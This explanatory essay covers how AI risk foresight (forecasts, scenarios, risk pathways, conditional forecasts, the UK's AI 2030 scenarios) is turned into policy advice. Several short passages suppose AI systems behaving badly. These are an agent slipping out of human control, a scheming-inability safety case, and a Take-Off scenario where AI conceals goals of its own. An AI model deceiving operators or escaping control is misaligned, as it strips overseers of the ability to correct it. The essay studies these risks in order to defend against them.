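# Turning foresight about advanced AI into recommendations for governments and civil society

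## What risk pathway analysis is and what it is turned into

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Its formal methods developed over the twentieth century from military planning, consumer marketing and the academic study of science and technology, according to the Civil Society Foresight Observatory's *A Constellation of Possible Futures*. Foresight teams now apply these methods to advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Much of their writing concerns harms, such as how these systems might help someone make a biological weapon or put large numbers of office workers out of a job. A minister or union official who reads such an account still does not know what to do about it. Somebody has to turn it into a recommendation and get that recommendation to people who can act, and both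 steps can go wrong even when the analysis is sound.

Some governments do this work themselves. The UK has a team that advises ministers and trains civil servants. The team's introductory text is the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*. Canada has Policy Horizons Canada, and Singapore has the Centre for Strategic Futures. The OECD, an international organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, summarises risks and policy actions in *AI's potential futures*. Think tanks such as RAND, an American non-profit, write reports on AI and run exercises with officials. Smaller organisations specialise in prediction, including the AI Futures Project and Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts.

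The intended readers are civil servants, ministers, legislators, research funders, AI companies and civil-society groups (charities, unions, campaigns, professional bodies and community organisations). Producers and recipients overlap a good deal. For example, BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation*, a guide for people who assess foresight projects, includes communities and foundations among the practitioners.

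### Forecast, scenario and risk pathway

A writer can describe the same danger, such as mass job loss, as a forecast, a scenario or a risk pathway, and readers easily confuse the three.

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent probability that systems able to automate virtually all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reported the figure to South African readers. In January 2028 people should be able to say whether such systems exist, but the forecast will seem reasonable either way because its range is centred on even odds. It also covers only what the systems will be able to do, not how many employers would use them or how fast.

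A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, says scenarios rest on internally consistent assumptions and are "neither predictions nor forecasts". For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, researchers used scenarios to examine job loss in 26 tabletop games between April 2025 and May 2026. A tabletop game is a facilitated discussion in which players respond to an invented crisis. In these games, the crisis came from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. The games typically brought together ten to sixteen players for two hours, including former officials and leaders from business and civil society. The players could debate what a government should do without first agreeing on how likely the crisis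 was. In nearly every game, they warned that whole categories of workers might lose their jobs faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond.

A risk pathway is a chain of causes that leads from a hazard to a harm. The approach comes from engineering. Assessors of nuclear power stations work out which sequences of events could damage the reactor core, and how probable they are, so that engineers can add protection at the critical points. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* and called this part of it "risk pathway modeling", a term Chin (2025) adopted in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Chin starts from a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event (a change in circumstances) and a consequence. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard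 is a model with the relevant scientific capability, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts the capability as the hazard because it may or may not lead to harm, since a model that is good at biology can also be used for medical research.

One can build a pathway for job loss from a remark of Chin's and the findings of RAND's games, although job loss is not among the six catastrophic risks that Chin models. The hazard is that AI systems become able to do most office work. Employers then dismiss staff faster than the staff can retrain or find other jobs. Households lose their wages, and income-tax receipts shrink just as demand for public spending rises sharply. The government cannot pay for the support people need, and political instability follows. These links are inferred rather than measured, since RAND took its part from what players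 said, and Chin mentions unemployment and unrest only to illustrate a second-order effect, a harm that arises in response to an earlier one.

The forecast helps a finance minister judge how soon to worry. The pathway also shows where the minister could step in, for example with a tax that does not depend on wages, so that lost wages do less damage to tax revenue. Someone who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether any course of action would change that chance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026).

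### From pathway to recommendation

Turning foresight into recommendations takes four steps: describing the pathway, finding what could change it, choosing what to recommend, and delivering the recommendation in a form its audience can use. Information can be lost at each step.

Any description of a risk pathway leaves out most of the world. Wisakanto and colleagues see a trade-off between studying a few threats in depth and covering many, and they choose breadth because they think a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also criticize AI assessors for often failing to write down their assumptions, which prevents others from telling how far the conclusions apply. Scenario writers have to leave out even more. The research group Convergence Analysis reviews a study that listed 14 uncertain features of AI's future. The possible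 values of those features combine into more than 15 million scenarios, which Kilian and colleagues reduced to four with the help of expert forecasts, so the final set excludes anything the experts failed to imagine.

A straight chain from hazard to harm also leaves out feedback. In the job-loss pathway, unrest might push a government to restrict AI, and the restriction would slow the dismissals that caused the unrest. Chin accepts that feedback loops drive some risks, and Convergence Analysis observes that safety engineers have moved away from cause and effect towards the theory of complex systems. This seems a valid objection to treating pathways as a full account of a risk, but a weaker one to using them as a working tool, since an official who wants to intervene needs to know at least roughly the order of events.

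To find what could change the pathway, an analyst looks for intervention points, which are steps at which a named actor could make the harm less likely or less severe. Convergence Analysis notes that one actor may be able to change what another must take as given. For example, a trade union can bargain over notice periods but cannot rewrite the tax code, and the reverse is true of a finance ministry. An analyst who writes for a single audience will therefore tend to leave out points that only others could use. Chin separates measures that suit a whole class of risks, such as customer identity checks to guard against deliberate misuse, from measures that fit one stage of one pathway. Analysts may be tempted to stop at the general measures, which they could have proposed without analysing the pathway.

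Choosing among the possible measures requires weighing their cost, their political prospects and the chance that events take another course. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the UK government now has five scenarios for checking the last of these. At this stage, the link between a measure and the risk pathway can get lost. The OECD's summary lists ten risks and ten priority actions, but the two lists only partly match. Racing between developers and the concentration of power appear on both. Cyberattacks are the first risk listed, yet no action mentions them. One action is to prepare the workforce for job displacement, which is not among the ten risks. Liability rules or risk management might well help against cyberattacks too, but the summary doesn't explain how.

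Analysis can also shade into advocacy when it is turned into recommendations. Analysis makes claims about what leads to what, which evidence can count against, while advocacy tries to get somebody to act and depends on values as well as facts. A recommendation needs some of both, and its author can be open about that by stating the goal. For example, if a government wants to keep displaced workers out of poverty, it should have emergency payments ready before the layoffs start. Facts alone will not settle what to do. Sarma and colleagues explain that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still choose differently because they weigh security against innovation differently.

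The *Daily Maverick* opinion piece contains both analysis and advocacy. Its forecast is analysis by the AI Futures Project, while the columnist's complaint that institutions plan as though they had decades is advocacy. Advocacy is appropriate in an opinion column, and it is part of a campaign group's job. Problems arise when readers cannot tell the advocacy from the analysis, or when an author picks a pathway because it ends at a policy the author already wanted.

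The analysis may be delivered as a policy brief, a public report, an interactive tool or an exercise. None of these has room for everything the analysts know, and qualifications tend to be cut first. Press coverage of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* included the interval. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described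 Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. That is a fair summary, but it omits the range and the fact that METR was measuring test scores. Longer works can have the same problem. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that the year in the title had been their most likely date for AGI, not their median.

A foresight report also leaves out the discussion that produced it. The Government Office for Science tells civil servants that this discussion is often as important as the output. If so, officials who only read the report miss much of the benefit, which is one argument for having them take part in foresight exercises.

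### Why advanced AI is a hard case

Assessors in established industries can usually draw on records of past failures and on systems whose behaviour engineers understand. Assessors of AI have little of either, and the technology changes while they work. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in a single year. The estimate covers one company and one index, and METR is unsure how much of the acceleration AI itself caused. Still, METR dates the change from October 2025, about halfway through the run of RAND's games, so the technology was advancing faster during the last games than during the first. A recommendation can be out of date by the time it reaches a minister. Sarma and colleagues expect annual assessments to be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and advise planners to agree in advance on observable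 triggers for a rethink.

Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey just one year before. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. The AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work is much earlier, with even odds before 2028. Definitions explain only part of the gap, since white-collar work is not all work and employers may not replace workers as soon as machines can do their jobs. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute paid AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong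 records of prediction, to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI. Convergence Analysis reports that the two groups had not converged after months of debate.

People who write recommendations therefore cannot wait for the experts to agree, and if they rely on a single date, they take a side in the dispute. Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan as defence planners do, by preparing for plausible and grave contingencies without first settling how likely they are. This is sensible up to a point, but a ministry can prepare for only so many contingencies, and deciding which are plausible enough reopens much of the experts' disagreement.

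ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that most of what outsiders know about the technology and its risks has come from the AI companies. Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusual access, letting them see internal data and interview staff. But Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and indicate where evidence was missing. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that an account of what is accelerating AI development would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

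That defence has some merit, because if speed is the danger then instructions for speed are dangerous. But a foresight team that builds a pathway on METR's finding has to take one of the links on trust, and so does every official who reads the resulting advice. After its games, RAND recommended that governments build the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems themselves and stop relying on what the companies report. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would do much worse. These views are compatible only if government evaluators get inside the companies, as METR did, and can share more of what they find than METR could.

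## Finding the points in a pathway where action could help

Safety engineers draw pathways in two directions. In a fault tree, they start from the harm and work backwards through what must have gone wrong at each stage. In an event tree, they start from a first event and work forwards, with a fork wherever a safeguard might hold or fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use both for AI. One of its event trees begins when a developer releases an inadequately safeguarded model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes to trick people into handing over passwords. The analyst then asks whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. Depending on the answers, the result ranges from a minor disruption to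 a widespread failure of the power grid.

Every fork in such a tree is a possible intervention point. The developer could act at release, security teams at detection and grid operators at the last fork. A fault tree also shows how causes combine. The analyst joins causes with AND if the harm needs all of them, so blocking any one prevents it. Causes are joined with OR if any one is enough, which means all of them must be blocked. Touzet and colleagues suggest giving priority to the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm.

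A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees around one critical event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the critical event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Barriers on the left, such as limits on computing power, are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right, such as internationally coordinated shutdown procedures, are meant to limit the damage. This layout is useful to someone writing recommendations because different bodies are often responsible for preventing the event and limiting the damage. Flood engineers use a comparable chain of source, pathway and receptor.

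None of these diagrams represents feedback well, which was the objection to straight chains in the previous section. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Touzet and colleagues describe, represents it better. The analyst models a system as a set of controllers, each of which acts on something and receives reports back, and looks for unsafe actions. For example, an automated filter might approve a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the human override might arrive late. The filter and the human reviewer may each be working as designed, so the place to act is the link between them.

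### Where the measures fall in six catastrophic risks

Chin's August 2025 paper covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions before drawing its pathway. Cyberattacks and gradual loss of control differ greatly on these dimensions.

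| Dimension | What it asks | Cyberattacks | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the harm depend on capable action? | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Is a human or an AI acting? | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | Is there one agent or many? | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Do causes lead to the harm in a direct line? | Linear | Non-linear |
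| Reach | Does the harm spill over onto third parties? | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a response to an earlier one? | First-order | Variable |

Linearity matters most when looking for intervention points, because a chain of events describes only linear risks well. Chin classes gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as non-linear and the other four risks as linear.

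Action could help at each step of the cyberattack pathway. A developer first builds and deploys a model with offensive cyber capabilities, and one measure is to reduce those capabilities. A malicious actor then uses the model to carry out an attack, which stronger cyber defences could stop. The attack damages critical infrastructure, disrupts supply chains or heightens international conflict, and further measures could contain that harm. Any of these measures could have filled the gap on cyberattacks in the OECD's list of actions. Chin cites Stuxnet as a precedent, a computer worm that reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of service at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant around 2010. Stuxnet is good evidence that software can do serious physical damage, but it provides little evidence of how much AI adds to the danger.

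In other pathways, the useful measures come at different points. For sudden loss of control, Chin places them almost entirely at the start, where developers would halt work on models approaching dangerous levels of automated research. This pathway comes from a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones, and by that point little can be done. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks. Most people want such AI, so the measures come later, in managing how society adopts it and making sure that displaced people can meet their basic needs. For geopolitical conflict, the measures mostly concern relations between states and have little to do with how anyone builds AI. A government that puts all its effort into regulating developers would therefore cover some of the six risks much better than others. Chin concludes that acting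 early in the chain is necessary but insufficient.

### What numbers add

Chin assigns no probabilities, but an analyst who does can compare measures. The numbers in this example are invented. In a given year, there is a 0.2 chance that criminals use an AI model to attack a power company's network from outside. If they do, there is a 0.5 chance that they get past its defences, and if they get past, a 0.1 chance that the backup system fails and the region loses power for weeks. The probability that all of this happens is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. Better defences that cut the attackers' chance of getting past from 0.5 to 0.25 would halve the overall risk to 0.005.

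Halving either of the other figures would have the same effect. The arithmetic is therefore no reason to prefer one step in a single chain to another, and the choice depends on what each measure costs and who has the authority to carry it out.

Now suppose there is also a 0.1 chance that the criminals bribe an employee to let them in. This bypasses the company's outer defences but not the backup system, which still fails one time in ten, so the insider route adds another 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the criminals use only one route in any year, we can add the two probabilities to get a total of 0.02.

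| Measure (all figures invented) | Outside attack | Insider attack | Total | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | None |
| Halve the chance of getting past the defences | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 | A quarter |
| Halve the chance that the backup fails | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Half |

An analyst who had drawn only the outside attack would have told the company that better defences would halve its risk, when they would cut it by only a quarter. The backup is the better place to act because both routes run through it. Better defences could still be the right purchase if improving the backup cost, say, ten times as much. Readers can try this kind of calculation with online probability trees.

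For real risks, the hard part is getting the numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step procedure, which they developed using cyberattacks. First they choose scenarios. Combining their types of attacker, target and method can give 560 possibilities, which they narrow down by plausibility, past incidents and how AI helps attackers. Next they break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They treat attackers and attempts separately because AI might draw in new criminals or let existing ones work faster, which are different problems for the police.

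The third step is to estimate all of these quantities for a baseline world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. The fourth is to pick benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, relevant to each quantity. The fifth is to ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible annual losses. Comparing the results with the baseline isolates what AI contributes. It can also reveal a bottleneck, a step in a pathway so hard for attackers that a model able to do it would open up one or more whole pathways. Murray and colleagues advise aiming safeguards at these bottlenecks.

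They do not claim that the method suits diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. An analyst can still draw the job-loss pathway from the previous section and look for places to intervene, but should not expect the method to produce a trustworthy probability for the harm at the end of it.

### Asking how a policy would change a probability

Expert surveys are a quicker source of numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on the likelihood and severity of AI risks. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Such estimates could help a government decide which pathways to draw first.

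Analysts can use conditional forecasting to find out what would lower the probability of an outcome. They ask forecasters to estimate that probability twice, first assuming that a policy is in place and then assuming that it is not. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of the policy's effect.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tried this at a two-day workshop in 2023. Aldred (2023) reported the results in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. In one, society has chosen to keep AI at roughly its 2023 level. In another, an international body controls the only superintelligent system and prevents rivals. In a third, competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions to them, and by 2030 the human population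 is falling sharply without most people knowing. In the fourth, a company secretly lets a system improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Experts then listed developments that would make each picture more likely. The organisers took the twenty or so most important, matched them with possible policies and turned them into forecasting questions. About 20 people took part, and on average five or six answered each question.

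The largest effects concerned programs, then new, that run a language model repeatedly so that it can pursue a goal by itself. Participants worried that such programs would improve their own code. They put the chance of this at 90 per cent if models could keep calling themselves through their API, the channel by which software sends requests to a model, and at 67 per cent if the US restricted that access. Adding a ban on openly releasing the most powerful models (an "export control") lowered the estimate to 60 per cent. Participants gave API restrictions only a 7 per cent chance of adoption by 2027, and the two policies together 5 per cent.

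Participants were also doubtful about other policies. They gave a 15 per cent chance to limits on computing capacity by 2027 and a 16 per cent chance to a US-China treaty on openness about large training runs by 2030. They put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 2 per cent.

An advocacy group could use the API figures to estimate how much a campaign would help. With a 7 per cent chance of restrictions, the overall probability of self-improving programs is 0.07 × 67 + 0.93 × 90, or about 88 per cent. A campaign that raised the chance of restrictions by ten percentage points would lower that probability by 2.3 points. The group could then compare this with what the same money might achieve elsewhere. A general statement that API restrictions look promising would not allow that comparison.

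However, the inputs are too weak to support much of this. Metaculus itself described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". It is also unclear from the API questions what else to assume when restrictions exist. By the participants' figures, export controls would also exist in most such cases. If the 67 per cent covers those cases, the numbers imply that API restrictions alone would lower the probability only to about 85 per cent, and that most of the benefit comes from having both measures. A legislator deciding whether to pass one or both would need to know whether this is right, but medians from half a dozen people cannot settle it.

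A conditional forecast can also mix the effect of a policy with the effects of whatever led to it. Someone asked to imagine that the US has restricted API access will probably imagine a reason for it too, perhaps an accident that has already made companies more careful. Part of the drop from 90 to 67 per cent may then be due to the accident. The workshop's results make this likely, since participants thought limits on computing power by 2025 were three times as probable (30 per cent against 10) if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first. To count as moderate, a disaster only had to lead a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly.

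That last pair of estimates probably yields the workshop's most usable advice. If governments are much more ready to act after a scare, people who want a policy should draft it beforehand. This holds whether the true figures are 30 and 10 or 40 and 20.

Conditional forecasts have done less to settle deeper disagreements. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which sceptical and concerned forecasters tried to find out why they disagreed. A typical pair were 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The organisers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was expected to close the gap by about 1.2 points. A policy that makes sense only if one side is right will therefore still be contested in 2030, even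 if all of those questions have clear answers by then.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

A pathway can also end in the loss of an option. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments might become unable to restrain AI development even if they all wanted to. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind an international agreement under which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

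Barnett identifies 15 developments that would undermine such an agreement. Three concern losing track of chips or of what people run on them. Four would make the limit on computing power ineffective, for example by letting developers train a dangerous model with less of it. Three involve the creation or release of a "catastrophically dangerous" model, a term that covers models that could do great harm themselves and models that could speed up the building of a dangerous successor. The other five are political, such as companies lobbying against restraint or states refusing inspections.

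Barnett concentrates on training because it is the narrowest point in the pathway. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Once the model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. In Barnett's table of dependencies, eight of the other fourteen developments could directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model. Like the backup system in the invented example, this step is part of several routes. The power company could repair its backup, but Barnett rates the development of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

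His five recommendations can each be traced to a development they are meant to prevent or catch early.

| Recommendation | Development it addresses | Barnett's rating of reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Track existing AI chips | Chips spread too widely to locate | Difficult |
| Keep the chip supply chain concentrated | New chips become too hard to track | Difficult |
| Develop ways to monitor chips | Developers or states evade monitoring | Reversible |
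| Track AI capabilities | Someone trains or releases a dangerous model before officials know of it | Almost impossible |
| Engage in diplomacy | States refuse international verification | Reversible |

Under these proposals, governments could track chips by requiring each new one to report its location in order to work, and by steering small buyers towards renting computing power online instead of owning chips. To track capabilities, they could require AI companies to report incidents and test results, protect whistleblowers, and station inspectors permanently at the companies. The US and China could begin by telling each other where their main AI data centres are.

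None of the five recommendations targets the developments that would make the computing limit ineffective. Barnett rates two of these, more efficient training methods and entirely new approaches to AI, as almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, or between 9 and 3,600 over two years. Tracking chips would help somewhat, since efficient methods are more dangerous when there are many unmonitored chips to use them on. Still, a government could follow all five recommendations and find that its limit no longer covered the models it was meant to cover. Barnett probably left out measures to slow this research because they would already be a form of restraint, and he wants measures that governments can adopt before they have decided on any restraint.

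Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. The strength of this argument depends on the costs of acting early, which he calls relatively small but doesn't estimate. Requirements such as location tracking would affect every buyer of new chips, even if restraint never proved necessary. The pathway also assumes a particular kind of restraint, based on an agreement that Barnett helped to draft. He accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that would rely on legal liability or on reports from companies, and those governments would need a different pathway.

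### Objections to the method

The bribed employee in the invented example shows how a missing route can distort advice. Chin acknowledges that each of his diagrams shows only one scenario for a given risk. Drawing the pathway in more detail can make the problem worse. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates the likelihood of a broad step, such as a hostile state getting into a network, allows for methods that nobody has listed. Once the analyst splits the step into named methods, the calculation leaves out any others.

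*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that outside reviewers draw their own pathways and compare them with the developer's. Google DeepMind had assumed that an AI would need to understand its situation and act stealthily to cause severe harm, and the reviewers replied that ordinary unreliability could cause it too. Two teams may still overlook the same possibility, which is a reason to favour measures near the end of a pathway. A working backup, for example, helps against intruders whose methods nobody foresaw. Sudden loss of control is harder to address this way, because there is almost nothing to strengthen near the end of that pathway.

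Multiplying the steps' probabilities is also misleading when the steps depend on one another. Suppose the analyst took the 0.1 chance of backup failure from records of ordinary power cuts. Criminals skilled enough to get past the defences might also know how to sabotage the backup, which could raise the figure to 0.3 and triple the risk of an outside attack to 0.03. Analysts can account for this by asking experts to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. This is difficult when experts estimate the steps separately. Murray and colleagues warn that each expert may picture a different attack, so the combined figure may not correspond to any attack that could really occur. Murray's team tries to avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. Where analysts cannot avoid dependence, they can use Bayesian networks, which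 record how the probability of one event changes with another.

Attackers also respond to what defenders do. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing gang that learns from 100 failed attempts before making its 101st, so a model that treats every attempt alike will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Attackers can also change route. If better defences led a quarter of the outside attackers in the invented example to bribe an employee instead, the total risk would be 0.01875, and the measure that seemed to cut the risk by a quarter would have cut it by about 6 per cent. Analysts can allow for this by asking how a determined opponent would respond to each proposed measure, and by updating the estimates as incidents come in. They will not foresee every response, but asking the question should at least make them suspicious of a measure that blocks one route and leaves an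 easy alternative open.

Finally, a number can look more reliable than the judgement behind it. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to precise figures even when their accuracy is doubtful. One way to address this is to publish ranges. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values as well as a best guess, and Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of probability. Some conclusions also hold even when the estimates are far off. In the invented example, halving the chance of backup failure halves the total risk whatever the other numbers are, while the benefit of better defences depends on how common insider attacks are.

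Murray and colleagues add that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words like "significant", and they ran a small test to see whether an expert would notice bad ones. They sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, so it cannot show how often other experts would catch such errors.

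## Testing recommendations against several possible futures

A measure that would work in one risk pathway may fail if events take a different course. Analysts therefore stress-test a proposed policy by checking how it would perform in each of several scenarios, a method some call wind-tunnelling. They are usually looking for a robust recommendation, meaning one that does acceptably well in all the scenarios considered, though it may not be the best in any of them.

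The simplest stress test varies only one thing, such as AI's role in a familiar activity. In *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026), the analyst takes an activity such as marking essays and imagines AI first assisting the person who does it, then taking over parts of it, and finally replacing the person, to find the point at which the university's published rules break down. A government has to allow for the pace of AI progress, ownership of the technology and relations between states all changing at once, and it can use scenarios to vary them together.

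### How the UK built its scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023, after consulting over 70 experts from industry, academia and policymaking. It worked fast to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, and its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warns that the team may have missed some evidence or perspectives as a result.

The team began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to the future of AI but that nobody can predict with confidence. These were how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would behave towards one another. For each factor, the team described two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. It then compared every outcome with every other and discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations,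 leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each. Because the experts chose for variety, the scenarios do not necessarily each have a one-in-five chance of coming true.

The report is dated January 2024, but the Office did not publish it until April 2025. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science had replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The team kept the method but rewrote all the evidence and narratives. There are now six uncertainties because the team separated job losses from adoption, since how many people use AI and how it affects their jobs are different questions. The team also merged two of the old scenarios and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

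Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Higher scores mean more capable AI, wider access, better security, more adoption, more job losses and more cooperation.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
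| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the team thinks plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than that of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows and most organisations keep AI under tight control. AI is as capable in Open Frontier as in Slow Burn, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, and criminals do. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, but employers mostly keep people involved. AI can do the same in Transformation Economy, where employers mostly replace people. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and conceals goals of its own.

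Some scores changed sharply. Take-Off scores 1 for safety, while its nearest predecessor, "AI on a Knife Edge", scored 4, partly because Take-Off absorbed an older scenario about unpredictable AI. The only future with the most capable AI is also the one with the worst security, so none of the five scenarios includes AI that is far better than human experts and still under control. If a policy does well in Take-Off, a department cannot tell whether it is a good response to very capable AI or only to AI that deceives its operators. The Government Office for Science itself points out a similar gap, since its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though laws or public distrust could keep adoption low.

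### Why the scenarios leave out UK policy and probabilities

Both sets of scenarios are "policy off", meaning they leave out anything the UK government might do in response. If a scenario already contained a British licensing law, officials could not use it to find out what difference such a law would make. Most of the experts thought governments would have to act to contain the risks and secure the benefits, so the team deliberately included no largely benign future in the 2023 set.

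It is hard to keep policy out of a scenario completely. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries (an intelligence alliance that includes the UK) have agreed on safety standards with other allies, and AI has transformed public services. Both would presumably require the British government to act. An official using this scenario to test whether Britain should sign up to international standards would find that the scenario already assumes it has.

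The Office also gives no probabilities. It treats AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this. Leaving them out is also practical, because experts would dispute any published figure and departments can begin work without one. But someone still has to decide how much attention Take-Off deserves compared with Slow Burn.

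### What departments are asked to do

The Office gives departments six prompts, which Aldane also sets out for civil servants. Officials should ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, how they would know which future was arriving, and where their plan would fail. They should consider which scenario is best for the UK or for their own objective, and how people elsewhere would see it. Finally, they should identify what the UK can influence, including whether their own proposal makes one of the scenarios more likely. This last point is easy to overlook because stress tests usually assume that the policy doesn't affect which future arrives.

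Suppose a finance ministry responds to the job-loss pathway in the first section by proposing to rely more on taxing company profits. The Office has not tested this proposal against different futures, but its narratives suggest how the proposal would fare.

In Slow Burn, few people lose their jobs and a market correction has cut business investment, so the change brings little benefit and comes at a bad time. In Augmented Growth, real wages rise and income tax remains a reliable source of revenue. The new tax would help somewhat in Open Frontier, where many displaced workers take lower-paid jobs while productivity rises. Transformation Economy is the emergency the ministry had in mind, with unemployment at recession levels and welfare spending rising as tax receipts fall. But most of the profits go to companies overseas, and a tax on profits declared in Britain would miss them. In Take-Off,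 owners of capital receive a growing share of national income, so the tax might raise a lot of revenue.

The proposal therefore does badly in one of the two futures where it is most needed. The pathway alone would not have revealed this problem, because it traced the lost wages but not the profits. The ministry could drop the proposal or redesign it to cover what foreign AI companies earn from British customers.

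The Office recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also test a plan against shocks, such as the failure of a policy they were counting on. In one of the Office's examples, safety checks for AI fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in every possible use.

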